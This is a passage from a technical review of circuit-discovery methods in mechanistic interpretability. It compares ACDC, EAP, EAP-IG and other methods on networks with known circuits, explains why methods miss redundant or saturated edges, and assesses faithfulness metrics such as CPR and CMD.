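| Method | Median AUROC | Mean AUROC | Mean average precision | Median precision at true size or below | Median recall at true size or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.956 | 0.581 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.615 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
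| EAP | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.487 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.914 | 0.489 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.553 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.509 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.352 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Cross-validation selected one GCL configuration specifically for the AUROC columns, so GCL's other scores may come from a different configuration.

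AUROC alone overstates how well ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP recover the true circuit. Their median AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.98, but when their circuits could be no larger than the true one, their median recall was only 0.56 to 0.59. On a typical network, they missed about two in five of the true edges. ACDC's precision was higher, probably because it can return fewer edges than the limit allows.

Larger circuits contain most of the true edges that smaller ones miss. When the methods could keep 10% of the network's edges, median recall rose to 0.98 for ACDC, 1.00 for EAP-IG and 0.85 for EAP, while precision fell to 0.34, 0.29 and 0.23, respectively. The true edges are therefore usually near the top of the ranking, but false ones are mixed in with them. This makes the returned circuit good enough as a shortlist of components to examine by hand, but not as a description of the algorithm.

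The methods rank differently by average precision. EAP-IG moves ahead of ACDC, which suggests that neither is clearly better. The gap of 0.004 between their median AUROCs is too small to matter across 16 networks. EAP drops to sixth place, slightly below GCL and edge-level subnetwork probing. EAP has a higher mean AUROC than edge-level probing, so on average it must rank true edges well overall but place more false ones in the first few positions.

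The two versions of the paper also show that researchers can use an answer key to choose a method's settings, which inflates its score. In the earlier version, Tan and colleagues tried 14 configurations of GCL on the test networks and highlighted the one with the best median, 0.902, acknowledging that they had selected it after seeing the results. Cross-validation on other networks would have selected a configuration with a median of 0.876. The newer version relies on cross-validation. Researchers who intend to report a single circuit should also choose ACDC's threshold or the penalty weight in subnetwork probing without using the test networks' answer key, since they couldn't choose the best-scoring setting on a network that has no key.

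### Ten sparsity levels instead of all thresholds

Tan and colleagues ranked ACDC first and PGExplainer fifth when they calculated AUROC using all thresholds. The ranking changed when they used circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges. EAP-IG then came first, followed by PGExplainer with a median of 0.950 and GCL with 0.946, while ACDC and EAP were slightly lower.

Part of the reason is that ten sizes give a coarse curve. In the 262-edge network, the larger sizes are about 13, 26, 52, 131 and 262 edges. Suppose a method has 14 of the 15 true edges in its first 52. The last one could be in position 53, behind 38 false edges, or in position 131, behind 116. The area under the full curve differs between these cases, but a curve with points only at 52 and 131, joined by a straight line, gives both the same area. This lowers the score of a method that places true edges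 just after one of the fixed sizes and raises the score of one that places them just before the next.

The effect is larger when the circuit is small, because each true edge then makes up more of the score. The smallest levels add almost nothing. In a network with 110 edges, the 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% levels are each less than one edge. Median recall was zero up to the 0.5% level for every method except node-level subnetwork probing.

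That exception shows another problem with fixed levels, which is that the same nominal level can mean quite different circuit sizes for different methods. Node-level probing already had a median recall of 0.35 at the 0.1% level, which allows only one or two edges even in the largest network. Its circuits must have been larger than the nominal size, presumably because selecting a few nodes brings in all the edges between them. ACDC's circuits may instead be smaller than the nominal size. At the 100% level, the other methods return the whole network, while ACDC returns a circuit that it selects on validation data.

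The version with all thresholds is better for comparing rankings because it uses all the information in the scores. Fixed levels are still useful for reporting precision and recall at sizes a researcher might choose, provided the actual sizes are reported too.

### Why EAP failed in one study and succeeded in the other

EAP's median AUROC rose from 0.000 in the first comparison to 0.960 in the rerun. The medians of ACDC, EAP-IG and the two versions of subnetwork probing all changed by less than 0.07, so whatever changed EAP's score had little effect on the other methods.

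The choice of summary statistic explains very little of the difference between the two comparisons. In the rerun, EAP's mean was 0.896, well below its median, so it did badly on a few networks. But with a mean that high, at most two of the 16 networks could have scored below 0.4. In the first comparison, the upper quartile was 0.393, so about 12 of the 16 scored below 0.4.

The choice of networks could account for more of the difference. More than half of the circuits in the first comparison had a single edge, and such a circuit gets an AUROC of zero if that edge ranks last. If EAP has particular difficulty with single-edge circuits, that would have affected many of the scores in the first comparison. But it isn't obvious why it would. If a single MLP block does all the computation, corrupting its input should have a large effect on the output and corrupting anything else should have almost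 none, so these circuits should be easy for EAP.

Gupta and colleagues suggest a different cause. They found very small gradients in the trained networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks were perfect on the validation data. This is plausible, because cross-entropy becomes nearly flat when a network gives the correct answer a probability near 1. It would also explain why EAP-IG did well, since that method measures gradients at blended inputs too, where that probability is lower.

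This explanation is incomplete, however. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which doesn't change when every score shrinks by the same factor. Small gradients also don't explain why EAP did well in the rerun on networks that SIIT had trained to near-perfect accuracy.

If the gradients carried no information, the ranking would be random and the AUROC would be about 0.5. A score of exactly zero means that either the method ranked every true edge below every false one or something went wrong in the calculation. Two kinds of implementation problem could produce this score.

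One possible explanation is that all of EAP's scores were smaller than the lowest cutoff, which would make every circuit empty. The curve would then be a single point at the origin, and the area under it would be zero unless the code added the opposite corner. This fits the very small gradients, and it would not affect EAP-IG if its scores were larger. The problem would also disappear in an evaluation that uses every score threshold, as the rerun did.

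The other possibility is a reversed sign. If the code gave important edges large negative scores and then kept the highest-scoring edges, the true edges would rank last. Syed and colleagues avoid this by ranking edges by absolute value. A reversed sign would produce scores near zero on exactly the networks where EAP worked best, but this explanation is less natural because the error would have to affect EAP without affecting EAP-IG.

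Both are conjectures from the published numbers. Tan and colleagues report using the same library for EAP-IG as Gupta and colleagues, which may be why the results for that method are closer. For plain EAP, the networks and the evaluation changed together, and the loss may have changed as well, so we can't identify the cause from the published scores. Running both sets of code on the same networks, with the same loss, would show whether the edge scores differ or only the way the researchers turned them into a curve.

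Until someone does this, the median of zero is weak evidence against EAP. The rerun is the better guide to EAP's accuracy, partly because its networks are more varied. It suggests that EAP is a reasonable first pass, but that its highest-ranked edges are less reliable than those of ACDC or EAP-IG. It does not explain why EAP scored so much lower on a few of the networks.

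## Why methods miss parts of a known circuit

A method can leave out a true edge for several reasons. Patching the edge may not change the output, even though the network uses the edge. The method may also estimate the edge's effect badly, or estimate it correctly but drop the edge because the effect falls below the cutoff. Each problem needs a different remedy, and some remedies make the other problems worse.

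### Two inputs that can replace each other

Suppose a component receives edges from A and B, and the network's output is A OR B. A and B are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising one edge at a time, by replacing its clean value with its corrupted one, leaves the other edge at 1, so the output stays at 1. Both edges therefore get a score of zero, and the method misses them. Denoising finds both, because putting either clean value into the corrupted run raises the output to 1.

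If a circuit computes A AND B, noising either input breaks the output, so noising finds both inputs. Denoising one input changes nothing while the other is still 0, so denoising misses both. If the circuit computes the sum A + B, noising or denoising either input changes the output, so both tests find both inputs.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these three cases OR, AND and ADDER gates, and treats every circuit as a combination of them. This is an idealisation, since real components exchange vectors and their responses vary by degree, but it predicts well which edges a method will miss.

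ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, finds only one of the two inputs to an OR gate. If it tests input A first, removing A's edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes that edge permanently. Removing input B's edge then changes the output to 0, so ACDC keeps B's edge. If it tested B first, it would keep A's edge instead.

To apply gradient methods, we can write OR as min(1, A + B) and AND as max(0, A + B − 1), with the loss as minus the output. On the OR gate's clean input, A + B is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the slope is zero and EAP scores both edges 0. Noising either edge alone does leave the output at 1, so these scores are correct, and a better approximation to this patching would still miss both edges.

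Integrated gradients do find both edges. As the input moves from corrupted to clean, A and B rise together from 0 to 1. The loss has a slope of −1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average slope is −0.5. Multiplying that by −1, the change from clean to corrupted, gives each edge a score of 0.5. With only five steps, the estimated score is 0.4.

| Method | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
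|---|---|---|---|
| Patching one edge, noising | neither | both | both |
| Patching one edge, denoising | both | neither | both |
| ACDC, noising | one | both | both |
| ACDC, denoising | both | one | both |
| EAP, slope on the clean input | neither | both | both |
| EAP, slope on the corrupted input | both | neither | both |
| Edge Pruning, noising | one | both | both |
| Edge Pruning, denoising | both | one | both |
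| Integrated gradients | both, 0.5 each | both, 0.5 each | both, 1 each |

Chen and colleagues confirmed the rows for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning on gates they built by hand. They used a one-layer transformer with two attention heads, each with a constant output, and chose the activation function after the heads to compute OR, AND or a sum. They ablated edges by setting them to zero. Which input Edge Pruning kept in the OR gate depended on the starting values of its masks. The test shows what each method does on an isolated gate, but it doesn't measure the error rate on a circuit with many gates.

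A single OR gate can make a method miss far more than one edge. If two parallel five-edge chains meet at an OR gate, ACDC removes one entire chain, so its recall on these ten edges is 0.5.

The usual search objective also rewards this mistake. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one from each OR gate. In one of their examples, a two-input AND gate and a two-input OR gate feed a sum. The network has six edges, and five are enough to reproduce its output. A method that looks for the smallest faithful circuit is therefore right to return five edges, but it is scored as missing one when its result is compared with the known circuit.

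### What one score per edge cannot express

Tan and colleagues give a general measure of how much two edges depend on each other. If δ is the change in loss from corrupting a set of edges, the interaction between edges 1 and 2 is

$$I(1, 2) = \delta_{\{1,2\}} - \delta_{\{1\}} - \delta_{\{2\}}$$

For the OR gate, the separate effects are 0 and 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. For the AND gate, the separate and joint effects are all 1, so the interaction is −1. For the sum, the separate effects add up to the joint effect of 2, so the interaction is 0.

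If each edge has one score, and the predicted effect of removing several edges is the sum of their scores, no pair of scores can describe an OR gate. Removing either input alone has no effect, so each score would have to be 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so the scores would have to add up to 1. Integrated gradients gives each edge a score of 0.5, which predicts the joint effect correctly but both separate effects incorrectly. It gives the edges of an AND gate the same scores, so a researcher can't tell from them whether the network needs both inputs or whether either one is enough.

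Tan and colleagues' approximation for small changes, which uses the curvature of the loss at the clean input, doesn't work here either. Both gates are locally linear at that input, so the approximate interaction is zero, while the true values are 1 and −1. They acknowledge that the approximation does not apply directly at sharp corners like those in these gates. The definition above still works but requires patching edges in pairs.

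Removing edges in pairs is practical on a benchmark network with 262 edges, which has 34,191 pairs, and far fewer if the researcher tests only pairs that enter the same component. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs. This test also misses any gate with three interchangeable inputs, because one input remains when the other two are removed.

A less compute-intensive option is to patch random subsets of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, include each component in a subset with probability *p*. They then estimate a component's individual effect by comparing the average effect of subsets that contain it with that of subsets that don't, assuming that effects roughly add up. In an OR gate, patching A matters only if the subset also contains B, so A gets a score of *p* instead of zero. In an AND gate, it gets 1 − *p*. A larger *p* therefore makes redundant components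 easier to find, but in a real network it also damages so much at once that individual contributions become hard to measure.

### Combining noising and denoising

Chen and colleagues propose running each method in both directions. Their version of ACDC sums the changes caused by noising and denoising an edge, and removes the edge only if the total is below the threshold. Their version of EAP adds the scores from the clean and corrupted slopes. Apart from a factor of two, this is the clean-corrupted baseline that Hanna and colleagues had already tested. For Edge Pruning, they train one set of masks in each direction and average the two sets, because training on both objectives at once can make the gradients interfere.

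In the worked example, the combined EAP scores are 1 for each OR or AND edge and 2 for each edge of the sum. Every true edge now has a positive score, but a method with a fixed limit on circuit size still selects the sum's edges first.

They also use the two circuits to label the gates. An edge that appears only in the noising circuit counts as AND, one that appears only in the denoising circuit as OR, and one that appears in both as ADDER. The two circuits need to be about the same size. If one is much larger, it can include ADDER edges that the smaller one leaves out, and those edges get the wrong label.

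Even with equal sizes, the rule conflicts with the table above. ACDC finds one edge of a two-input OR gate by noising and both edges by denoising. One edge therefore appears in both circuits, and the rule mislabels it as ADDER. The rule also mislabels one edge of a two-input AND gate as ADDER. The labels are more reliable with plain EAP, which finds all of a gate's edges or none.

Chen and colleagues ran most of their tests on GPT-2 small, using three tasks (IOI, the end year of a war, and agreement between words such as "girls" and "themselves") and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged the network's performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size. The difference was largest for EAP, as one would expect from a method that misses both inputs of an OR gate.

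They also generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair disagreed. If a method keeps an arbitrary input of each OR gate, noising circuits should disagree more than combined ones. The table shows how many more edges, on average, the noising circuits disagreed on for IOI.

| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | Edge Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
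| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The order fits the theory, since EAP makes no arbitrary choice between OR inputs. But the large numbers for Edge Pruning could also be due to its combined masks being averages of two training runs, since averages vary less than single runs whether or not the network contains OR gates.

In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, the inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect the repeated name. The inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. This makes sense if OR gates represent redundancy, though the mislabelling problem affects these results too.

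Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits were not significantly more faithful than the noising ones. They also did not test the combined method on a larger known circuit, so its effect on recall and precision is unmeasured. InterpBench would be an obvious benchmark for measuring it.

### Backups that start working after damage

In an OR gate, both inputs are active from the start. Trained language models can also compensate with components that do little until something else fails, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. They also found late MLP blocks that normally push down the most likely token. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts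 of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

A dormant backup is harder to find than an OR input. Suppose the output is A + C, where C outputs 1 only if the clean information is present and A's output is missing. A is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input, while C is 0 on both. Noising A replaces its clean output with the corrupted value everywhere, which switches C on. The total stays at 1, so noising doesn't reveal A, although denoising does. Swapping C's value in either direction changes nothing because the two values are the same. The researcher can detect C's role only by removing A as well.

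Patching edges avoids part of this problem. If the researcher corrupts only the edge from A to the output, C still receives A's clean value and stays off. The output falls to 0, so the method scores the edge from A correctly, but it still misses the edge from C.

Whether C belongs in the answer key depends on what the key is for. C does nothing when the network is intact, but any account of how the network responds to ablation has to include it. In InterpBench, only the later networks were trained in a way that guarded against backups like C.

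### Gradients that misjudge a real effect

Some edges have a large effect when patched but a small gradient score. Kramár and colleagues studied these false negatives in attribution patching, which scores components with the same product that EAP uses for edges. They tested it on language models with up to 12 billion parameters and found two common causes.

Methods that rely on linear estimates can miss part of a circuit when attention is saturated. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a head attends almost entirely to one position, whose score is 10 points above the rest. Corrupting the key lowers that score by 20, and the attention weight falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. But the slope at the clean value is only about 0.000045, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.0009, about 1,100 times too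 small.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, and these estimates can be inaccurate where the attention softmax is saturated. Compiled networks are an extreme case. Tracr multiplies its attention scores by 100, so where a program selects a single position, the softmax's slope is practically zero. EAP can then miss the head's query and key edges even if patching them would break the program.

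Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the attention weights exactly with the corrupted query or key, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network:

$$s = \left(\text{attn}^{\text{patched}} - \text{attn}^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \text{attn}}$$

Doing this for all queries and keys together adds less computation than two forward passes. When the task was to name a city's country, it accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives among attention components.

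The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and these effects can have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. If a method estimates the indirect effect as −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is.

The remedy, which Kramár and colleagues call GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time to break up the cancellation. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Of the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected in one test, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as cancellation between direct and indirect effects would predict. The third had no direct effect, so it must have had a different cause,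 perhaps two indirect paths that cancelled. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when the researcher averages over many prompts.

Effects can also cancel between inputs. Taking absolute values before averaging, as HISP does, fixes this without any extra passes.

The very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues found in their SIIT-trained networks are a less certain cause. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change the ranking of the edges, but shrinking them by different amounts on different inputs can. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the correct answer's logit is proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability of that answer, so an input where *P* is 0.99 counts about 100 times as much as one where *P* is 0.9999. An edge that matters only on the inputs where the network is most confident could therefore rank much lower. Using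 the logit difference instead avoids this weighting.

### Inputs and cutoffs that hide an edge

In compiled networks, the choice of inputs can hide edges used by an ordinary branch of the program, as well as position-only edges. If an edge matters on 1% of input pairs, a random sample of 50 pairs will contain none of them about 60% of the time. Even in a much larger sample, an edge with an effect of 1 on those pairs would have an average effect of only about 0.01. Researchers can use the program to choose pairs in which a given variable changes and the answer changes with it.

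Testing with a single type of ablation is not enough to show that a component is unused, because some components have no effect under one type but a clear effect under another. In the InterpBench network that copies its input, one circuit component had no effect under resampling or mean ablation, but Gupta and colleagues report an effect of 0.35 for every component in that circuit under zero ablation. The component may supply a constant that the network needs, although it would be odd for different components to have exactly the same effect. In the network that detects spam, by contrast, resampling a circuit component always changed the answer, but setting it to zero never did.

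Cutoffs cause misses even if every score is accurate. Suppose ten edges enter a sum and removing each one raises the loss by 0.08. With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC removes all ten, one at a time, because no single increase exceeds the threshold, even though the total increase is 0.8. A limit on circuit size also causes misses. If the true circuit has 66 edges and the method can return at most 50, it must miss at least 16.

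On InterpBench, cutoffs and imperfect rankings probably cause more misses than redundancy does, since Tan and colleagues recovered most of the missing edges in their rerun by allowing larger circuits. This may not be true of language models, where researchers have found far more backup behaviour.

### Finding the cause of a miss

The missed edge closest to the output is the best place to start, because missing it may have caused the method to miss everything upstream of it. The steps below assume a noising method. For a denoising method, the two directions swap places in steps 4 and 5.

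1. **Compare the formats.** Check that the method and the answer key treat queries, keys and values the same way, and that no clean-up step deleted the edge after the method had found it.
2. **Look at the score.** If the edge ranks just below the cutoff, the cutoff caused the miss. For ACDC, rerun the search with a lower threshold.
3. **Compare the activations.** If the edge carries the same values on the clean and corrupted inputs, choose new pairs that change the relevant variable. If it never varies on valid inputs, try zero ablation.
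4. **Noise the edge alone.** If the output changes a lot but the method's score is low, the estimate is wrong. Recalculating the attention weights tests for saturation, and GradDrop tests for cancellation. For ACDC, a large effect here means that an earlier removal changed what the edge does. If the average effect is near zero, check individual inputs for effects with opposite signs.
5. **Denoise the edge alone.** If noising had no effect but denoising restores the output, another component can do the same job.
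6. **Noise it together with others.** Start with edges into the same component, then try components with a similar function. An effect that appears only in combination points to a backup or a larger group of interchangeable inputs.
7. **Question the answer key.** If none of these tests produces an effect, the trained network may not use the edge, and the method may have been right to leave it out.

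Most of the remedies also let in false edges. Only some of these costs have been measured on known circuits.

| Remedy | Cost in false positives |
|---|---|
| Keep more edges | High. ACDC's median precision roughly halved in the rerun by Tan and colleagues when it could keep a tenth of all edges. |
| Choose new input pairs | Probably low if they are valid inputs for the task. SIIT did not suppress outside components on other inputs. |
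| Use zero ablation | High. In the SIIT network for `frac_prevs`, the largest effect outside the circuit rose from 0.09 to 0.43. |
| Use integrated gradients or recalculate attention | Unmeasured for the attention fix. EAP-IG had higher average precision than EAP in the rerun, so better gradients need not add false edges. |
| Use GradDrop or absolute values | Unmeasured. Small random effects no longer average out, so unimportant edges can move up the ranking. |
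| Add denoising | Unmeasured. The combined list includes the false edges from both directions. |
| Patch edges in pairs | Potentially high. With 34,191 pairs, a false alarm rate of 1% gives about 340 false alarms. |

Adding denoising to noising could lower precision more than it raises recall. For example, suppose a network's circuit has 15 edges, and noising and denoising each return 15 edges, 10 of them true. If the two lists share nine true edges and no false ones, the combined list has 11 true edges and 10 false ones. Recall rises from 0.67 to 0.73, but precision falls from 0.67 to 0.52.

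Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to produce a shortlist and then patching each candidate individually, which removes false positives with little extra computation. For redundant components, however, this check has to use the same intervention that found them. If the researcher finds two OR edges by denoising and then checks each by noising, both will fail the check and be left out of the circuit again.

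## Checking faithfulness metrics against known circuits

Edge AUROC and average precision can be computed only when the true circuit is known. Researchers who study ordinary language models don't know the true circuit, so they judge a proposed circuit by how the network behaves when everything outside it is ablated. Networks with known circuits can be used to test whether these behavioural scores are a good substitute. If they are, true circuits should score well, and methods with better scores should find more of the true edges.

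### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

They measured faithfulness by comparing the circuit's logit difference with the full network's. Newer work often adds a baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, which presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing methods on language models, define it as

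$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* is the logit difference, *N* is the full network, *C* is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full network. The value can also be below 0 or above 1.

The baseline can change the score considerably. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has 2. If ablating everything leaves a difference of 0, faithfulness is (2 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.5. If the corrupted inputs favour the other name, ablating everything might give −4, and the same circuit would score (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75.

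A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour. To test this, Wang and colleagues remove the same group of components *K* from the circuit and from the full network, and check that the two still behave alike. The difference

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(N \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every group *K* in the circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such groups, so in practice researchers can test only some of them.

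A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary components. For each component, there should be some group *K* of other components such that removing the component changes the circuit's behaviour after *K* has been removed.

An OR gate shows how the criteria differ. If the network computes A OR B, a circuit with only A is perfectly faithful and minimal. It is not complete, because removing A leaves the circuit's output at 0 and the network's at 1. A circuit with both inputs is faithful, complete and minimal. Removing B alone doesn't change the output, but removing it after A does, so B isn't superfluous.

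*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to hard-coded and discovered circuits. The hard-coded circuits met the criteria, while the discovered ones met them to varying degrees. This is reassuring about the tests, but hard-coded circuits are an easy case because ablating the inactive, unused components of a compiled network can hardly harm its performance.

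### The area scores CPR and CMD

A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so a single faithfulness score says little unless the circuit's size is also known. Mueller and colleagues therefore score a method over a whole range of sizes. If *C*<sub>k</sub> is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share *k* of the edges, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

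$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues estimate both by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges and joining the points with straight lines. To compare methods that return nodes with methods that return edges, they count a node as all of its outgoing edges.

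The table gives faithfulness curves for two imaginary methods, P and Q, at five sizes.

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, Q | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Each interval contributes its width times the average of its two end values. For P this gives

$$\text{CPR} = 0.1(0.3) + 0.1(0.75) + 0.3(0.95) + 0.5(1) = 0.89$$

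$$\text{CMD} = 0.1(0.7) + 0.1(0.25) + 0.3(0.05) + 0.5(0) = 0.11$$

The same calculation for Q gives a CPR of 0.99 and a CMD of 0.17. Q scores better than P on CPR but worse on CMD because some of Q's circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full network does, which CPR rewards and CMD penalises. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) therefore suggests using CPR when the goal is to find the parts that help a network do a task, and CMD when the goal is to explain the full algorithm, including the parts that work against the correct answer.

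*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for finding such harmful parts, because parts with large absolute scores enter the circuit early and lower its faithfulness. This can happen, for example, when three edges contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the logit difference, for a total of 1. Ranking them by absolute value gives faithfulness of −3, −1 and 1 as the edges enter, while ranking them by signed value gives 2, 4 and 1. The distances from 1 add up to 6 for the absolute ranking and 4 for the signed ranking, so the signed ranking has the better CMD. With contributions of +3, −2 and +1, however, the absolute ranking does better. The objection applies mainly when harmful edges rank ahead of the helpful ones they counteract.

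Neither score has a natural worst value, but with the ten sizes used, 0.75 is a useful reference point for CMD. A method gets this score if its circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole network, because CMD is computed with a straight line between the results at 50% and 100% of the edges. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, so a CMD near 0.75 means the method's circuits were close to useless even with half of the network's edges.

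Large circuits also account for most of both scores. The range from 20% to 100% of the edges makes up four-fifths of the area, but the true circuits in the rerun by Tan and colleagues had a median size of 5.7% of the edges. A method's behaviour near the true size therefore has little effect on its score.

Researchers already use CMD to rank methods on models whose circuits are unknown. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports results on Llama 3.1 for RelP, a method that modifies how gradients pass through the network. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. These results don't establish whether RelP also found more of the true edges than other methods, because checking that requires a network with a known circuit.

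### Do better scores mean more true edges?

Tan and colleagues measured both CMD and average precision on the same 16 networks with known circuits.

| Method | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean average precision (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.043 | 0.581 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.047 | 0.509 |
| EAP-IG | 0.054 | 0.615 |
| PGExplainer | 0.105 | 0.553 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.138 | 0.352 |
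| EAP | 0.168 | 0.487 |
| GCL | 0.179 | 0.489 |

The two rankings agree only partly, with a rank correlation of about 0.68, which could easily be chance with only seven methods. ACDC and EAP-IG do well on both measures. But edge-level subnetwork probing almost matches ACDC on CMD, while its average precision is clearly lower. EAP's CMD is more than three times that of edge-level probing, yet their average precision is nearly the same. Node-level probing has the worst average precision but a better CMD than EAP and GCL.

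Differences in how the methods are trained explain some of this. Subnetwork probing optimises something close to what CMD measures, while GCL is not trained to preserve behaviour. CMD is therefore a weak check on any method that optimises faithfulness directly, because a good score may only reflect that optimisation.

CPR adds no information beyond CMD here, because the two scores add up to 0.999 for every method in the table, which is the full width of the range from 0.1% to 100%. They can add up to this only if faithfulness almost never rises above 1. That makes sense for networks that already do their task almost perfectly, since a circuit has no room to do better. On language models, the two scores can disagree, as they do for P and Q.

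The scores also respond to different mistakes. The earlier example of a 262-edge network with 15 true edges shows this if the circuit does nothing until all 15 are present. One method ranks 14 true edges first but puts the last one in position 100. Another, as before, ranks 15 false edges first and then all 15 true ones.

| Ranking | Average precision | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 14 true edges first, the last in position 100 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
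| 15 false edges first, then all 15 true edges | 0.32 | 0.15 |

The first method has found nearly the whole mechanism, but its circuits don't work until they contain 100 edges. The second produces working circuits much sooner, but they include many useless edges. A researcher who wants to read the algorithm off the circuit would prefer the first, even though the second scores better on CMD. The contrast will usually be milder, because real circuits often work partly when an edge is missing. Still, this is a plausible reason for EAP's poor CMD, since a few essential edges far down its ranking would worsen its CMD much more than its average precision.

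Mueller and colleagues also report both kinds of score, but on different networks. They trained a transformer with a known IOI circuit, following InterpBench's approach, and measured edge AUROC on it. They measured CMD on language models. The table shows some of their results, and its CMD scores are for GPT-2 small.

| Method | Edge AUROC, known IOI circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small on IOI |
|---|---|---|
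| EAP-IG, activation space | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, input space | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exhaustive edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exhaustive edge patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but ranks the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Information flow routes, which compares the vectors that components write and read without intervening on the network, ties with EAP-IG in input space on AUROC but does far worse on CMD. Over all ten methods that Mueller and colleagues tested, apart from the random one, the rank correlation between CMD and AUROC is about zero. Leaving out exhaustive patching raises it to about 0.35. This comparison is weaker evidence than the results of Tan and colleagues because it includes only one known circuit, and because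 Mueller and colleagues ran exhaustive patching on fewer examples, since it takes so long.

Changing the ablation used for discovery from corrupted activations to averages slightly raised EAP's AUROC, but made its CMD on GPT-2 small about ten times worse. Mueller and colleagues expected circuits found with corrupted activations to do better on CMD, because they also used corrupted activations to test the circuits. CMD therefore partly measures whether the discovery method and the test remove information in the same way. The effect was smaller on Qwen 2.5, another small language model, where CMD was 0.18 with averages and 0.15 with corrupted activations.

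### True circuits that fail the test

A low faithfulness score would be strong evidence against a circuit if true circuits always scored highly. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the 16 main networks of InterpBench. They ablated all nodes outside the ground-truth circuit at once and measured accuracy, the share of outputs that stayed the same.

| Task | Accuracy, mean ablation | Accuracy, zero ablation |
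|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (`frac_prevs`) | 0% | 13% |
| Share of opening tokens minus closing ones | 53% | 25% |
| Copy the input unchanged | 63% | 63% |
| Repeat each token incrementally | 64% | 64% |
| Reverse each word, with exceptions | 84% | 55% |
| Extract the unique tokens | 89% | 54% |
| Is each word's length odd or even? | 91% | 90% |
| Detect spam | 100% | 99.5% |

The true circuits had a median accuracy of 86% with mean ablation and 84% with zero ablation across all 16 networks. Requiring at least 90% accuracy would have rejected nine of the 16 true circuits with mean ablation and ten with zero ablation.

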